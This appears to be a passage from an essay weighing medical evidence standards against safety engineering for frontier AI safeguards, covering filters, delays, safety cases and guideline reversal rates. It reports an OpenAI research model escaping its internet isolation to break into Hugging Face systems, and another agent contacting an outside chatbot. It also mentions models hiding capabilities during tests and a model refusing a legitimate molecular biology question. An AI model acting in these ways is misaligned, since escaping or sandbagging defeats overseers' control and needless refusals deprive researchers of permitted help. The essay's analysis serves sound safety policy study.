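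Faster AI progress makes *T* smaller. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it historically did. If that pace halved the filter's useful life to six months, waiting would be worthwhile only for a study shorter than about three and a half months, and few medical trials finish that quickly.

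Irreversible harm also makes waiting less attractive. If the damage can't be repaired, its costs continue, so suppose each month of harm costs $20 million in total. Adopting the filter for the full twelve months is then worth $72 million, while waiting for even a three-month study is worth $70 million.

Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022) applied this kind of reasoning to tests of toxic chemicals in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*. They found that a test's value depends strongly on how soon it gives a result, so a quick test can be worth more than a slower, more precise one. They also compared two kinds of regulator. One weighs expected costs against expected benefits and can always reach a decision. The other restricts a chemical only when about 95% sure that the risk exceeds a fixed limit, and clears it only when equally sure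 that the risk does not. If the evidence is too weak for either conclusion, this regulator asks for more data while people remain exposed, so a high standard of proof can amount to a decision to leave things as they are.

In the table, adopting the filter while studying it is always better than waiting. Health economists call this "approval with research". Under the alternative, "only in research", officials withhold a decision until the data arrive. According to *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, withholding may be the only option when a decision is hard to reverse, or when approval would make it harder to collect the data. Medicare roughly followed the "only in research" approach for the Wingspan brain stent, and surgeons cannot easily undo a brain operation. A company can switch off a filter in an afternoon, so the case for acting early is stronger for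 the filter than for a law requiring it.

New AI systems can be hard to reverse too. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that people can learn about either by scaling it up or by waiting. If they cannot scale it back down, going slowly preserves the option of stopping if bad news arrives, but it also delays the benefits. The paper proves that a cap on the speed of scaling, which the regulator adjusts as information comes in, gives the best worst-case guarantee. The model assumes that the regulator can observe how far a company has scaled the technology and can enforce the cap, which would be difficult in practice, and the proof does not establish how tight the cap should be. Both sides of the AI debate can therefore appeal to reversibility, since Casado wants to keep the option of regulating later and supporters of a slowdown want to keep the option of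 stopping.

The calculation also needs numbers that may not exist. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, whom Casper and colleagues quote, think it is "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI, because there is no past data to calibrate the estimate. Sometimes, though, a rough judgment is enough. With no study available, the invented filter is worth adopting if its chance of working is above 40%, and experts may agree that the chance is above 40% without agreeing on an exact figure.

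This calculation doesn't help with catastrophes, because almost any safeguard would pass. If the harm averaged $10 billion a month, a 0.04% chance of working would justify the filter. GRADE also allows strong recommendations on weak evidence in some life-threatening situations. But to choose between safeguards, people also need to know what each one costs and whether it could make matters worse.

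### What precaution costs

Filters block legitimate research as well as dangerous requests. In September, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several AI models how a soap-like chemical helps to remove human DNA from patient samples so that researchers can study the microbes in them (*Asking open models about molecular biology*, bede.im, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Quick, a molecular biologist, marked the answers between 60% and 85%, and two of the open-weight models scored higher than Opus 5.

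This was a single question, so it cannot show how often researchers meet such refusals. But lost research adds to the filter's cost, and in the invented example another $1 million a month would cancel the filter's whole gain. The filter may also be less likely to work, because people with bad intentions can switch to the open-weight models too. How much less likely depends on whether those models would help with dangerous questions, which Constantinides and Quick did not test.

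Delay is another drawback, but some safety measures are meant to cause it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, could extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one, and committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day wait.

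The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the following medians.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
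| 60- to 90-day waiting period for every new model | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

The six weeks shrink to a few days because the company's other research continues. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might buy a year or two.

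These figures are forecasts with wide uncertainty, and the two analyses are not independent because they share a model. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown, with superintelligence delayed until 2040. A low estimate for modest measures therefore supports its case. But the reasoning is plausible, since a company that postpones one training run still has its existing models, staff and computers.

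The estimate leaves out the main purpose of Anthropic's delay, which was to improve the next model's safety and security. If researchers use the six weeks to fix a serious flaw, the delay could be worthwhile even if it barely slows progress. If the forecast is right, the public would lose little from the delay, because useful capabilities should arrive only a few days late. Anthropic may lose more if rivals release better models in the meantime.

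The last drawback, false confidence, may be the most serious. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no problems in tests does not mean the risk is low. They describe a study in which models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A company that relied on those scores would have missed the increase in errors.

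Companies also use safeguards to justify releasing models that they would otherwise hold back. If such a safeguard fails, the public may be worse off than if nobody had proposed it. In the invented example, suppose the company takes more risks because it has the filter, and these cause an extra $2 million of harm a month if the filter doesn't work. The chance that it doesn't work is 50%, so the expected harm is $1 million a month, which cancels the expected gain from adopting the filter without a study. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice, so a company has little basis for judging whether the expected gain from its own safeguards exceeds this kind of harm.

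## The case for using safety engineering instead of medicine as the model

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power decide how much risk is tolerable, work out how an accident could happen, study near misses, and explain in writing why they think a system is safe enough. They have never had randomised trials of disasters. Some AI safety researchers think this approach is a better model for frontier AI than clinical medicine. In their view, a lack of outcome data is normal for dangerous technology, and there are established ways to make decisions without it.

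### How engineers handle disasters they cannot count

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites aviation as an example of a clear limit on risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which "would prevent continued safe flight and landing" happen less than once in a billion flight hours. That is about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

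Test flights could not confirm that a new aircraft meets this limit. After *n* hours without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour, so confirming the limit would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the risk from parts whose failures they can count. In probabilistic risk assessment, they start with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and trace what happens if each protection works or fails. They also start with the disaster and work backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

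Suppose an aircraft becomes uncontrollable only if three hydraulic systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. If one event can disable all three, the risk is far higher. In 1989, fragments from a broken engine disabled all three hydraulic systems on a United Airlines DC-10.

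Near misses and minor failures help engineers find such mistakes before more people die. AI companies have started to collect them too. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI research model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September another agent found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

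### Linking risk to safeguards

Campos and colleagues adapt these methods to AI. A company would first set a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. Ideally, the tolerance would combine a probability, a severity and a period, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing $500 million in damage. If the severity is hard to measure, the company could describe a scenario and limit its probability. One of their examples is a 10% limit on the yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

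They think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as happens in other dangerous industries. Until regulators do, developers should publish their own. A company that never states a tolerance still accepts some level of risk when it decides its safeguards are good enough, but outsiders cannot tell what that level is. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve companies they examined below 25% on defining a tolerance.

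Because the company can't measure the chance of a catastrophe directly, it would track two kinds of proxy. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well the protections work, such as how often users get around a filter. The company would set thresholds for both and link them with an if-then rule. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, must have security at a specified level to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. If the company can't reach the required level of control, it must pause development.

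Companies' frameworks already contain if-then rules. Campos and colleagues add an explicit link between the rule and the tolerance, so that fixing any two of the three values determines the third. In a simplified version, let *r* be the yearly chance of a disaster without safeguards, *k* the share of that risk the safeguards remove, and *t* the tolerance. The company needs

*r* × (1 − *k*) ≤ *t*, or *k* ≥ 1 − *t*/*r*.

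If the tolerance is 1% and the uncontrolled risk is 5%, the safeguards must remove at least 80% of the risk. If a stronger model raises the uncontrolled risk to 20%, they must remove at least 95%. Campos and colleagues think few safeguards exist for the worst risks, so a company may have to limit its models' capabilities instead. A company whose best safeguards remove only 80% of the risk should not build the stronger model.

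Experts would estimate *r*, drawing on measurements where possible. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, an anonymous rating method that some medical panels also use. The experts might identify which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it added ten percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company, and those tasks would then become the test.

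### Making the argument open to challenge

A safety case sets out the reasoning from such evidence to the conclusion that a system is acceptably safe. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other British industries followed, often after disasters such as the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) explain in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* that the regulator typically sets a goal and leaves the company to show how it has met it. Independent assessors then challenge the company's argument.

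Suppose a company wants to release a chemistry assistant and claims that it will not give novices enough help to make a nerve agent. Its safety case, much shortened, might read:

- **Filter:** Testers made 2,000 attempts to get dangerous answers, and the filter blocked 1,990.
- **Monitoring:** Staff spotted nine of the ten successful attempts within an hour and could have suspended the accounts.
- **Reasoning:** A novice would need many dangerous answers, so staff would suspend the account before the novice had enough of them.
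- **Assumptions:** The testers are as skilled and patient as real attackers, attackers do not spread their questions over many accounts, and nobody can steal the model and run it without the filter.

A reviewer can now challenge the assumptions. For example, even if every test result in the safety case is accurate, an attacker with fifty accounts might collect the answers before anyone notices.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) made an early version of this proposal, arguing that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Under its guidelines, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them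 could veto the run, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026).

OpenAI was still working towards full safety cases when it wrote those guidelines. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes layers of safeguards and safety reviews. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short, as 日本時事新聞 reported. OpenAI oversees these decisions itself. This is weaker than the British arrangement, which requires a company to convince someone outside it.

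Safety engineers have also criticised how AI researchers use the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that most AI safety cases focus on tests of a finished model. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. By that standard, the chemistry company should also explain what it removed from the training data, which other designs it considered, and who will reopen the safety case when circumstances change.

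### How frontier AI differs from medicine

The best reason to prefer engineering is that the worst AI harms are rare or have never happened, so nobody can compare how often they occur with and without a safeguard. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries improved by learning from accidents, and that AI developers may not get that chance if the first serious accident is irreversible.

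This difference depends on the harm rather than the field. Accidents at work are common enough for researchers to count. The systematic review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* found evidence that legislation and enforcement reduce them, although the effects were fairly small. Researchers could similarly run trials of measures against frequent AI harms, such as bad medical advice from chatbots.

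AI systems also change faster than treatments, and even an unchanged model can become more dangerous if someone gives it better tools.

AI safeguards also face adversaries who look for ways around them, unlike a beta-blocker treating heart disease. If each attempt to get past a filter has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The model may be an adversary too, since it might hide what it can do during a test. Medicine's closest equivalent is drug resistance, in which bacteria evolve to survive an antibiotic, but bacteria can't learn what the safeguards are and plan around them, as an attacker or a model might.

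Finally, AI can harm people who never agreed to the risk. A patient can usually weigh a drug's benefits against its side effects and refuse it, but someone killed in an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. This supports having a public body set the limit on acceptable risk, as public bodies do for aircraft and reactors.

These differences do not all favour engineering. Nuclear power, like AI, involves rare disasters and harm to bystanders, but reactors change slowly and their equipment does not deliberately work against its operators. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have historically treated safety and security as separate fields, partly because deliberate attacks call for different methods. Medicine and safety engineering are both poor models for AI when it comes to changing systems and adversaries.

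### Missing failure records

Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because many similar pumps have run for years. Frontier AI has no comparable record for the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not understand in detail how AI harms could occur, and cannot rigorously show with current methods that meeting a control threshold keeps the risk below the tolerance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that the field has no stable scientific consensus because the technology has changed quickly.

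Suppose experts put the uncontrolled risk at 5% a year but could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. With a tolerance of 1%, the formula would require no safeguards if the true risk were 0.5%, but safeguards that remove 98% of the risk if it were 50%. Experience could not reveal the true risk soon enough. Under the rule used for aircraft, it would take about 300 years without a disaster to confirm that the yearly risk is below 1%, and the risk would have to stay the same throughout.

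Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards is also less reliable for AI than for machinery. If a filter and a monitor each miss 1% of dangerous requests independently, both will miss one in 10,000. But an attacker who finds one trick that fools both can succeed every time.

Feakins and colleagues point out that even a negligible chance of extinction could make the calculated risk infinite. Under British safety law, risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company can stop adding protections when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This avoids demanding zero risk, which is impossible, but someone still has to judge how much each protection helps.

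### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

A safety case can be wrong even when engineers have decades of experience with the system. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. The official Nimrod Review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long flying record was already safe. Sujan and colleagues cite the review for the criticism that poor safety cases have contributed to accidents by encouraging a "tick-box" approach, which results in what engineers call "paper safety".

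There is little evidence on how much good safety cases help, which weakens the reply supporters can make, that this one was badly prepared and a good one would have found the fault. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor" in *Safety Cases*. The main review they discuss, by Rinehart and others in 2017, relied on existing publications and on interviews in which people assessed their own work. Reports of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". The admission is notable because Habli has spent much of his career developing safety cases and co-wrote the articles by Sujan and Feakins.

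Better studies would be hard to run. Companies usually keep their safety cases confidential, and few managers would pay to develop the same system twice so that researchers could compare methods. Before-and-after comparisons can mislead, because industries often adopted safety cases after a disaster, when accidents would probably have become less frequent anyway. Sujan and colleagues also found that these industries were going through large economic and technical changes at the time.

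Habli and colleagues stress that most other safety activities have the same problem, so the useful comparison is between safety cases and alternatives such as a detailed set of compulsory technical rules. Safety cases could also plausibly do harm, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. A medical panel would recognise this situation, in which a practice has a convincing rationale and many satisfied users but few good tests of whether it works.

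### Using both models

Both medicine and engineering depend on expert judgment where data are lacking. A survey of security experts about hacking is much like a panel's vote on a heart drug, and a risk indicator can mislead in the same way as a surrogate outcome. But medicine has tested many more of its experts' recommendations against outcomes, so it is the better source on how often expert consensus is wrong.

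Safety engineering is more useful than medicine for deciding whether to run a particular system when it would be too dangerous to wait and see if it fails. An AI company can use it to find single points of failure, decide who may stop a training run, and state which assumptions would change its decision if they proved wrong.

Trials can still supply some of the evidence. An uplift study measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on a task, and researchers can assign that access at random. A company could also randomise users to different filter settings to learn how much legitimate work each one blocks. It could include both results in its safety case, alongside the estimates that still depend on expert opinion.

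## How often consensus recommendations are overturned

When researchers test an established medical practice and publish the result in a leading journal, they overturn it between a quarter and two-fifths of the time. When American heart specialists revise their own guidelines, they downgrade or reverse about one in eleven of their strongest recommendations. The first figure is a share of the practices that somebody chose to test, whereas the second is a share of all the strongest recommendations, whether or not anyone tested them afterwards.

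### Trials of established practices

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. It sorted the 1,344 that concerned a medical practice by whether the practice was new or established and whether it did better than the alternative.

| Result | New practice | Established practice |
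| --- | --- | --- |
| Better than the alternative | 756 (77%) | 138 (38%) |
| No better | 165 (17%) | 146 (40%) |
| Inconclusive | 60 (6%) | 79 (22%) |
| Total | 981 | 363 |

A reversal is a finding that an established practice is no better than a lesser one. Of the articles on established practices, 40% reported reversals, 38% reaffirmed the practice, and the rest gave no clear answer.

Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, extended the search to later years of the same journal (2011 to 2017) and to *JAMA* and the *Lancet* (2003 to 2017). They counted only randomised trials, and found 396 reversals among 3,017 of them:

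396 ÷ 3,017 = 13.1%

This looks much lower than 40%, but it has a different denominator. Of the 3,017 trials, 1,373 tested novel practices, which doctors used only within trials. A trial cannot reverse a practice that doctors have not yet adopted. Leaving out the novel practices gives a rate that one can compare with the earlier 40%:

3,017 − 1,373 = 1,644

396 ÷ 1,644 = 24.1%

The team first identified 415 apparent reversals, then looked for a systematic review of each practice to check whether other trials disagreed. They dropped 19 reversals that a review contradicted. Of the other 396, reviews confirmed 209 and were inconclusive on 109, and 78 had no suitable review. The confirmed reversals alone make up 12.7% of the 1,644 trials.

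This check explains little of the drop from 40% to 24%, because the rate would have been 25% without it. The choice of journals probably explains more. The 2013 sample came entirely from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where reversals made up 8.6% of original articles in the 2019 data, compared with 5.3% in *JAMA* and 4.3% in the *Lancet*. The difference may also reflect judgment, since the people classifying the articles have to decide whether a practice was established and whether a result was negative. Prasad settled disputed cases in the 2019 study, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

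Neither team measured how often expert panels are wrong. In the 2019 study, a practice could count as established if a guideline recommended it or if people used it outside trials, even if few did. Some of the 396 practices don't need a doctor, such as wearing an activity tracker to lose weight. In one trial, people who wore trackers lost less weight than people who didn't. To find out what happens to experts' recommendations, researchers have to track the recommendations themselves.

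### What happens to the strongest recommendations

Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) examined 11 guidelines that the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association published between 1998 and 2007, on subjects from heart failure to pacemakers. They looked for each Class I recommendation, the strongest class, in the next version of its guideline, and four reviewers compared the texts.

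Of the 619 recommendations, the panels kept 495 (80.0%) and downgraded or reversed 57 (9.2%). The reviewers found no counterpart for the other 67 (10.8%) and classed them as omitted.

People interpreted these numbers differently. Healio's *Durability of cardiology guideline recommendations varied over time* (2014) reported that the researchers wrote of the recommendations' "overall durability". A commentator in NEJM's *Poor Retention of Guideline Recommendations* (2014) found the study "disturbing" because they had expected the strongest recommendations to change very rarely.

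The average also hides large differences between guidelines. One panel kept 94.1% of its Class I recommendations and another kept only 15.4%. The low figure comes from a guideline with so few recommendations that its 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 45%, but the variation across all 11 guidelines was far greater than chance would produce. A study of a single guideline could therefore have greatly overestimated or underestimated how long expert recommendations last.

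### Whether weaker evidence predicted change

The guidelines gave an evidence level for 448 of the 619 recommendations, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time* (2014). Recommendations supported by several randomised trials lasted best.

| Evidence behind the recommendation | Kept | Downgraded, reversed or omitted | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
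| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several randomised trials | 90.5% | 9.5% | 1 (comparison group) |
| One trial, or observational data | 81.0% | 19.0% | 3.49 (1.45 to 8.41) |
| Expert opinion | 73.7% | 26.3% | 3.14 (1.69 to 5.85) |

The odds here are the share of recommendations that panels changed or dropped, divided by the share they kept. The odds are 0.36 (26.3 ÷ 73.7) for opinion and 0.105 (9.5 ÷ 90.5) for several trials, which gives an odds ratio of 3.4. Some panels changed far more than others, so Neuman and colleagues adjusted for differences between guidelines and got 3.14. In the unadjusted figures, opinion-based advice was about 2.8 times as likely to change (26.3% ÷ 9.5%), so the odds ratio shouldn't be read as how many times as likely a change was.

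Recommendations based on opinion did worse in the raw percentages than those based on a single trial or observational data, as one might expect, but the adjusted odds ratios for the two groups are almost the same. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap heavily, so the study can't establish which group was more likely to be overturned. Adjustment also raised the odds ratio for a single trial or observational data from 2.2 to 3.49 while slightly lowering the one for opinion. This could happen if opinion-based recommendations were concentrated in guidelines that panels were revising heavily anyway.

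The other reason is that panels treated the two kinds of advice differently. 2 Minute Medicine's *durability of cardiology clinical practice guidelines varies with level of evidence* notes that downgrades were most common for recommendations based on one trial or observational data, while omissions were most common for those based on opinion. Other researchers can repeat a small study and the next panel can reinterpret it, but an opinion with no study behind it leaves them nothing to repeat or reinterpret, so it may stay in the guideline untested until someone shortens the document. Surviving a revision is therefore weaker evidence for an opinion than for a recommendation that researchers keep testing.

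The NEJM commentator bet that guideline committees could not have predicted which of their recommendations would change. Evidence levels would have helped them only a little, because nearly three-quarters of opinion-based recommendations were retained and about one in ten of those backed by several trials were not. Panels downgraded or reversed only 3.8% of the trial-backed recommendations and simply omitted another 5.7%.

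### Downgrades without new research

Supplementary analyses by Neuman and colleagues suggested that new trials had contradicted few of the 57 recommendations that panels downgraded, although they did not design their study to find the reasons for the downgrades. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, many of the downgrades may instead have come from changes in how experts interpreted existing research.

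The 9.2% is therefore not a rate of medical reversal, and the true rate in this sample was probably well below it. But the finding still raises doubts about consensus, because if panels can read much the same studies and reach a different verdict a few years later, some of the original advice depended on who was on the panel.

Omissions are even harder to interpret, because panels also delete advice to shorten guidelines. *Evolution of the American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association* (DuBose-Briski, Yao and colleagues, 2019) compared the two societies' guidelines from 2008 to 2012 with those from 2013 to 2017. The number of recommendations fell by 715, from 2,713 to 1,998. Recommendations at level C, the lowest level of evidence, accounted for 504 of that drop. The guideline on one kind of heart attack went from 428 recommendations to 132.

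The number of recommendations with the best evidence also fell, from 343 to 223. Researchers are unlikely to have refuted a third of the best-supported advice in cardiology within five years. These are net totals, so they don't show how many recommendations panels added or moved to a different level, and most of the guidelines are later than the ones Neuman and colleagues studied. Still, the totals are a good reason not to count all 67 omissions as errors.

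### Outright reversals in guidelines

Gholami, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, used a much stricter definition. They counted a reversal only if a medical society's newer guideline advised against something the society had previously recommended and put no new test or treatment in its place. They searched the guidelines of 20 societies from 1990 to 2019 and found 129 topics with at least two guideline versions. They found 11 reversals across ten of these topics.

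About 8% of the topics had at least one reversal. The share of individual recommendations reversed is far lower, because each guideline contains many. If each guideline had 20 recommendations, for example, 11 reversals would be about 0.4% of all recommendations.

Societies cited new evidence for ten of the 11 reversals, including randomised trials for seven. Neuman and colleagues found the opposite for downgrades, probably because the definitions differ. A panel can soften "should" to "may" through discussion alone, but it needs a better reason to tell doctors to stop doing what it once told them to do. The exception was advice to consider placing a catheter in the lung artery of some patients with liver failure. The society cited no studies for either its 2005 recommendation or its 2011 reversal.

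Even a strict definition leaves borderline cases. One of the 11 concerned morbid obesity, which a society first listed as a reason to refuse a liver transplant and later called only a "relative" reason. Another researcher might well have called that a downgrade.

### Recommendations that nobody reviews again

When a panel publishes a new edition of a guideline, it may not have reviewed every recommendation in it. *Updated recommendations* (Martínez García, McFarlane and colleagues, 2014) examines nine partly updated guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England and Wales. The original versions contained 1,106 recommendations, and the median time to the update was 7.2 years.

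| What NICE did with the original recommendation | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not formally review the evidence | 783 | 70.8% |
| Deleted it | 124 | 11.2% |
| Made a small amendment without reviewing the evidence | 94 | 8.5% |
| Reviewed the evidence and replaced it | 78 | 7.1% |
| Reviewed the evidence and left it unchanged | 27 | 2.4% |

NICE replaced 7% of its recommendations overall. When it reviewed the evidence and kept advice on the subject, it replaced the old recommendation in 78 of 105 cases (74%). The 7% figure counts advice that nobody reviewed as if it had passed a review. The 74% figure comes from sections that NICE probably chose because it expected to change them.

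A replacement isn't always a correction either. NICE recorded its reasons for 33 of the 78, and in 11 of these it had only changed the writing style. In 21, the reason was new evidence. For example, NICE had told doctors that either of two hormones improved pregnancy rates after IVF, but it then recommended only progesterone because later studies had not supported the other.

This study also doesn't support the idea that recommendations based on weak evidence are more likely to change. Recommendations with the top grade made up 32% of those that NICE replaced and 22% of those it reviewed and kept. The comparison covers only 105 recommendations, so the difference could easily be due to chance and is only weak evidence against the larger cardiology study.

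The American College of Cardiology quotes an editorial on the cardiology study in which the physician Paul Shekelle argued that guideline organisations must spend more on checking existing advice. He thought this would also take a change of "mindset".

### How long COVID-19 advice lasted

During the pandemic, NICE ran "living" guidelines, in which staff searched for new evidence every week and could update one recommendation without waiting to revise the rest. On average, they published an update 29 days after something prompted it.

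*Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) measured how long 1,182 of these recommendations lasted between March 2020 and August 2022. It used survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event and can include cases where the event has not happened yet. The median life was 739 days, compared with about five years for whole NICE guidelines in an earlier study. Recommendations about interventions lasted a median of 354 days, with advice on drugs lasting 335 days and advice on other kinds of care lasting 775.

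The study counted a recommendation's life as over at any update or withdrawal, and an update could be just a new hyperlink or a clearer sentence. Even a "major" update could be a new review of the evidence that left the wording unchanged, or a move to another guideline. These lifespans therefore don't measure how long NICE took to find out that it had been wrong. The study also covered only 913 days, so it could not record a longer lifespan.

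The researchers found that consensus advice lasted a median of 739 days, compared with 321 days for advice based on quantitative studies. For advice about interventions alone, the medians were 354 and 205 days. In the cardiology study, by contrast, recommendations based on opinion lasted less well than those based on several trials. The difference is probably because new trials of COVID-19 drugs were appearing very quickly, and each gave NICE a reason to revisit advice based on earlier ones. Much of the consensus advice was about organising services, which few trials were testing. How long a recommendation lasts therefore depends on how quickly new evidence arrives as well as on how good the advice was.

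### Why tested practices are not typical

The trial figures of 24% and 40% don't apply to medicine as a whole, because researchers don't pick practices to test at random. Trials are expensive, and ethics committees usually want real doubt about which treatment is better, so researchers tend to retest practices that already seem doubtful.

In the 2013 results, new practices beat the alternative 77% of the time and established ones only 38% of the time. Treatments are unlikely to stop working once doctors adopt them. The gap more likely arises because developers test new treatments they expect to succeed, while researchers retest old ones they doubt.

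An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, of which 100 are useless. Researchers are good at guessing which ones are useless, so they test 50 of those and only 75 of the 900 useful ones. If every trial result is correct, they will overturn 50 of the 125 practices they test, a reversal rate of 40%, although only 10% of all the practices are useless.

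Selection can also work in the other direction. Companies may avoid paying for trials that could discredit a product they already sell, so some of the weakest practices might never be tested. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found that industry alone funded 9% of the trials behind their reversals, while non-industry funders alone funded 64%. In a similar period, industry funded between 35% and 49% of registered trials.

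Journals also select which trials to publish. A trial that confirms a familiar treatment is less newsworthy than one that overturns it, and may end up in a specialist journal. Herrera-Perez and colleagues accept that editors' choices could have affected their list. They studied three of the most prominent medical journals, where competition for space is fierce, so the reversal rate across all journals could be quite different.

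Some reversals are also mistakes, because a trial can be too small to detect a real benefit. Suppose researchers test 100 practices, 70 of which work, and each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit. They would miss the benefit in 14 of the 70. Together with nearly all of the 30 useless practices, that makes about 43 apparent reversals, 14 of which are mistakes. The check against systematic reviews guards against such mistakes, which is a reason to treat the 12.7% of confirmed reversals as a cautious count.

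Guideline studies have the opposite problem, because researchers can't refute a recommendation they haven't tested. Gholami and colleagues think this is one reason they found so few reversals. Most recommendations in gastroenterology rest on low-quality evidence, and good trials of them are rare.

Gholami and colleagues suggest that specialist societies are also slow to drop advice that a trial has contradicted. They cite research in which the societies' guidelines were more likely than journal editorials to keep recommending a contradicted practice. A low reversal rate in guidelines could therefore mean that the advice is good, that nobody has tested it, or that the society ignored a trial that contradicted it.

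The trials alone reveal little about untested practices. Suppose researchers have tested one-tenth of all established practices and correctly overturned 40% of those, or 4% of the total. The overall failure rate could then be anywhere from 4%, if every untested practice works, to 94%, if none does. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how researchers choose what to test.

### What range to use, and why it does not give a figure for AI

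When researchers decide to test an established medical practice, it is reasonable to expect a failure rate of about 25% to 40%. When a cardiology guideline is revised, each strong recommendation has about a 10% chance of being downgraded or reversed, and about a 20% chance of being downgraded, reversed or omitted. The 20% figure is closer to 10% for recommendations backed by several trials and 25% for those backed only by opinion. Nobody has measured what share of all consensus-based recommendations would fail a good trial, which is the figure that would be most useful to people writing AI standards.

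These rates describe medical recommendations and do not measure how often AI safeguards fail. Without outcome trials of safeguards against an AI catastrophe, there would be no reversals even if every safeguard were useless. The absence of refuted safeguards would therefore not be evidence that an AI company's safeguards work, just as the absence of reversals would not support a medical society's advice if nobody had tested it.

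The guideline rates do not transfer to AI safety standards either. The share of commitments that survive from one version of a company's safety framework to the next would be only weak evidence of whether those commitments worked. A company may drop a commitment because it costs too much, because rivals have not adopted it, or because a new law covers the same ground. Cardiology panels changed much of their advice without new research, and AI companies have even less outcome research to respond to.

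Even if the medical rates applied to AI safety standards, they might not settle whether to adopt a particular safeguard. The hypothetical biology filter discussed earlier was worth adopting without further study if its chance of working was above 40%. In the 2013 study, 38% of the articles on established practices reaffirmed the practice. If all the inconclusive articles also concerned practices that worked, the figure would be 60%. Whether the company should adopt the filter would therefore depend on how it counted the inconclusive articles.

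## What predicted reversal in medicine

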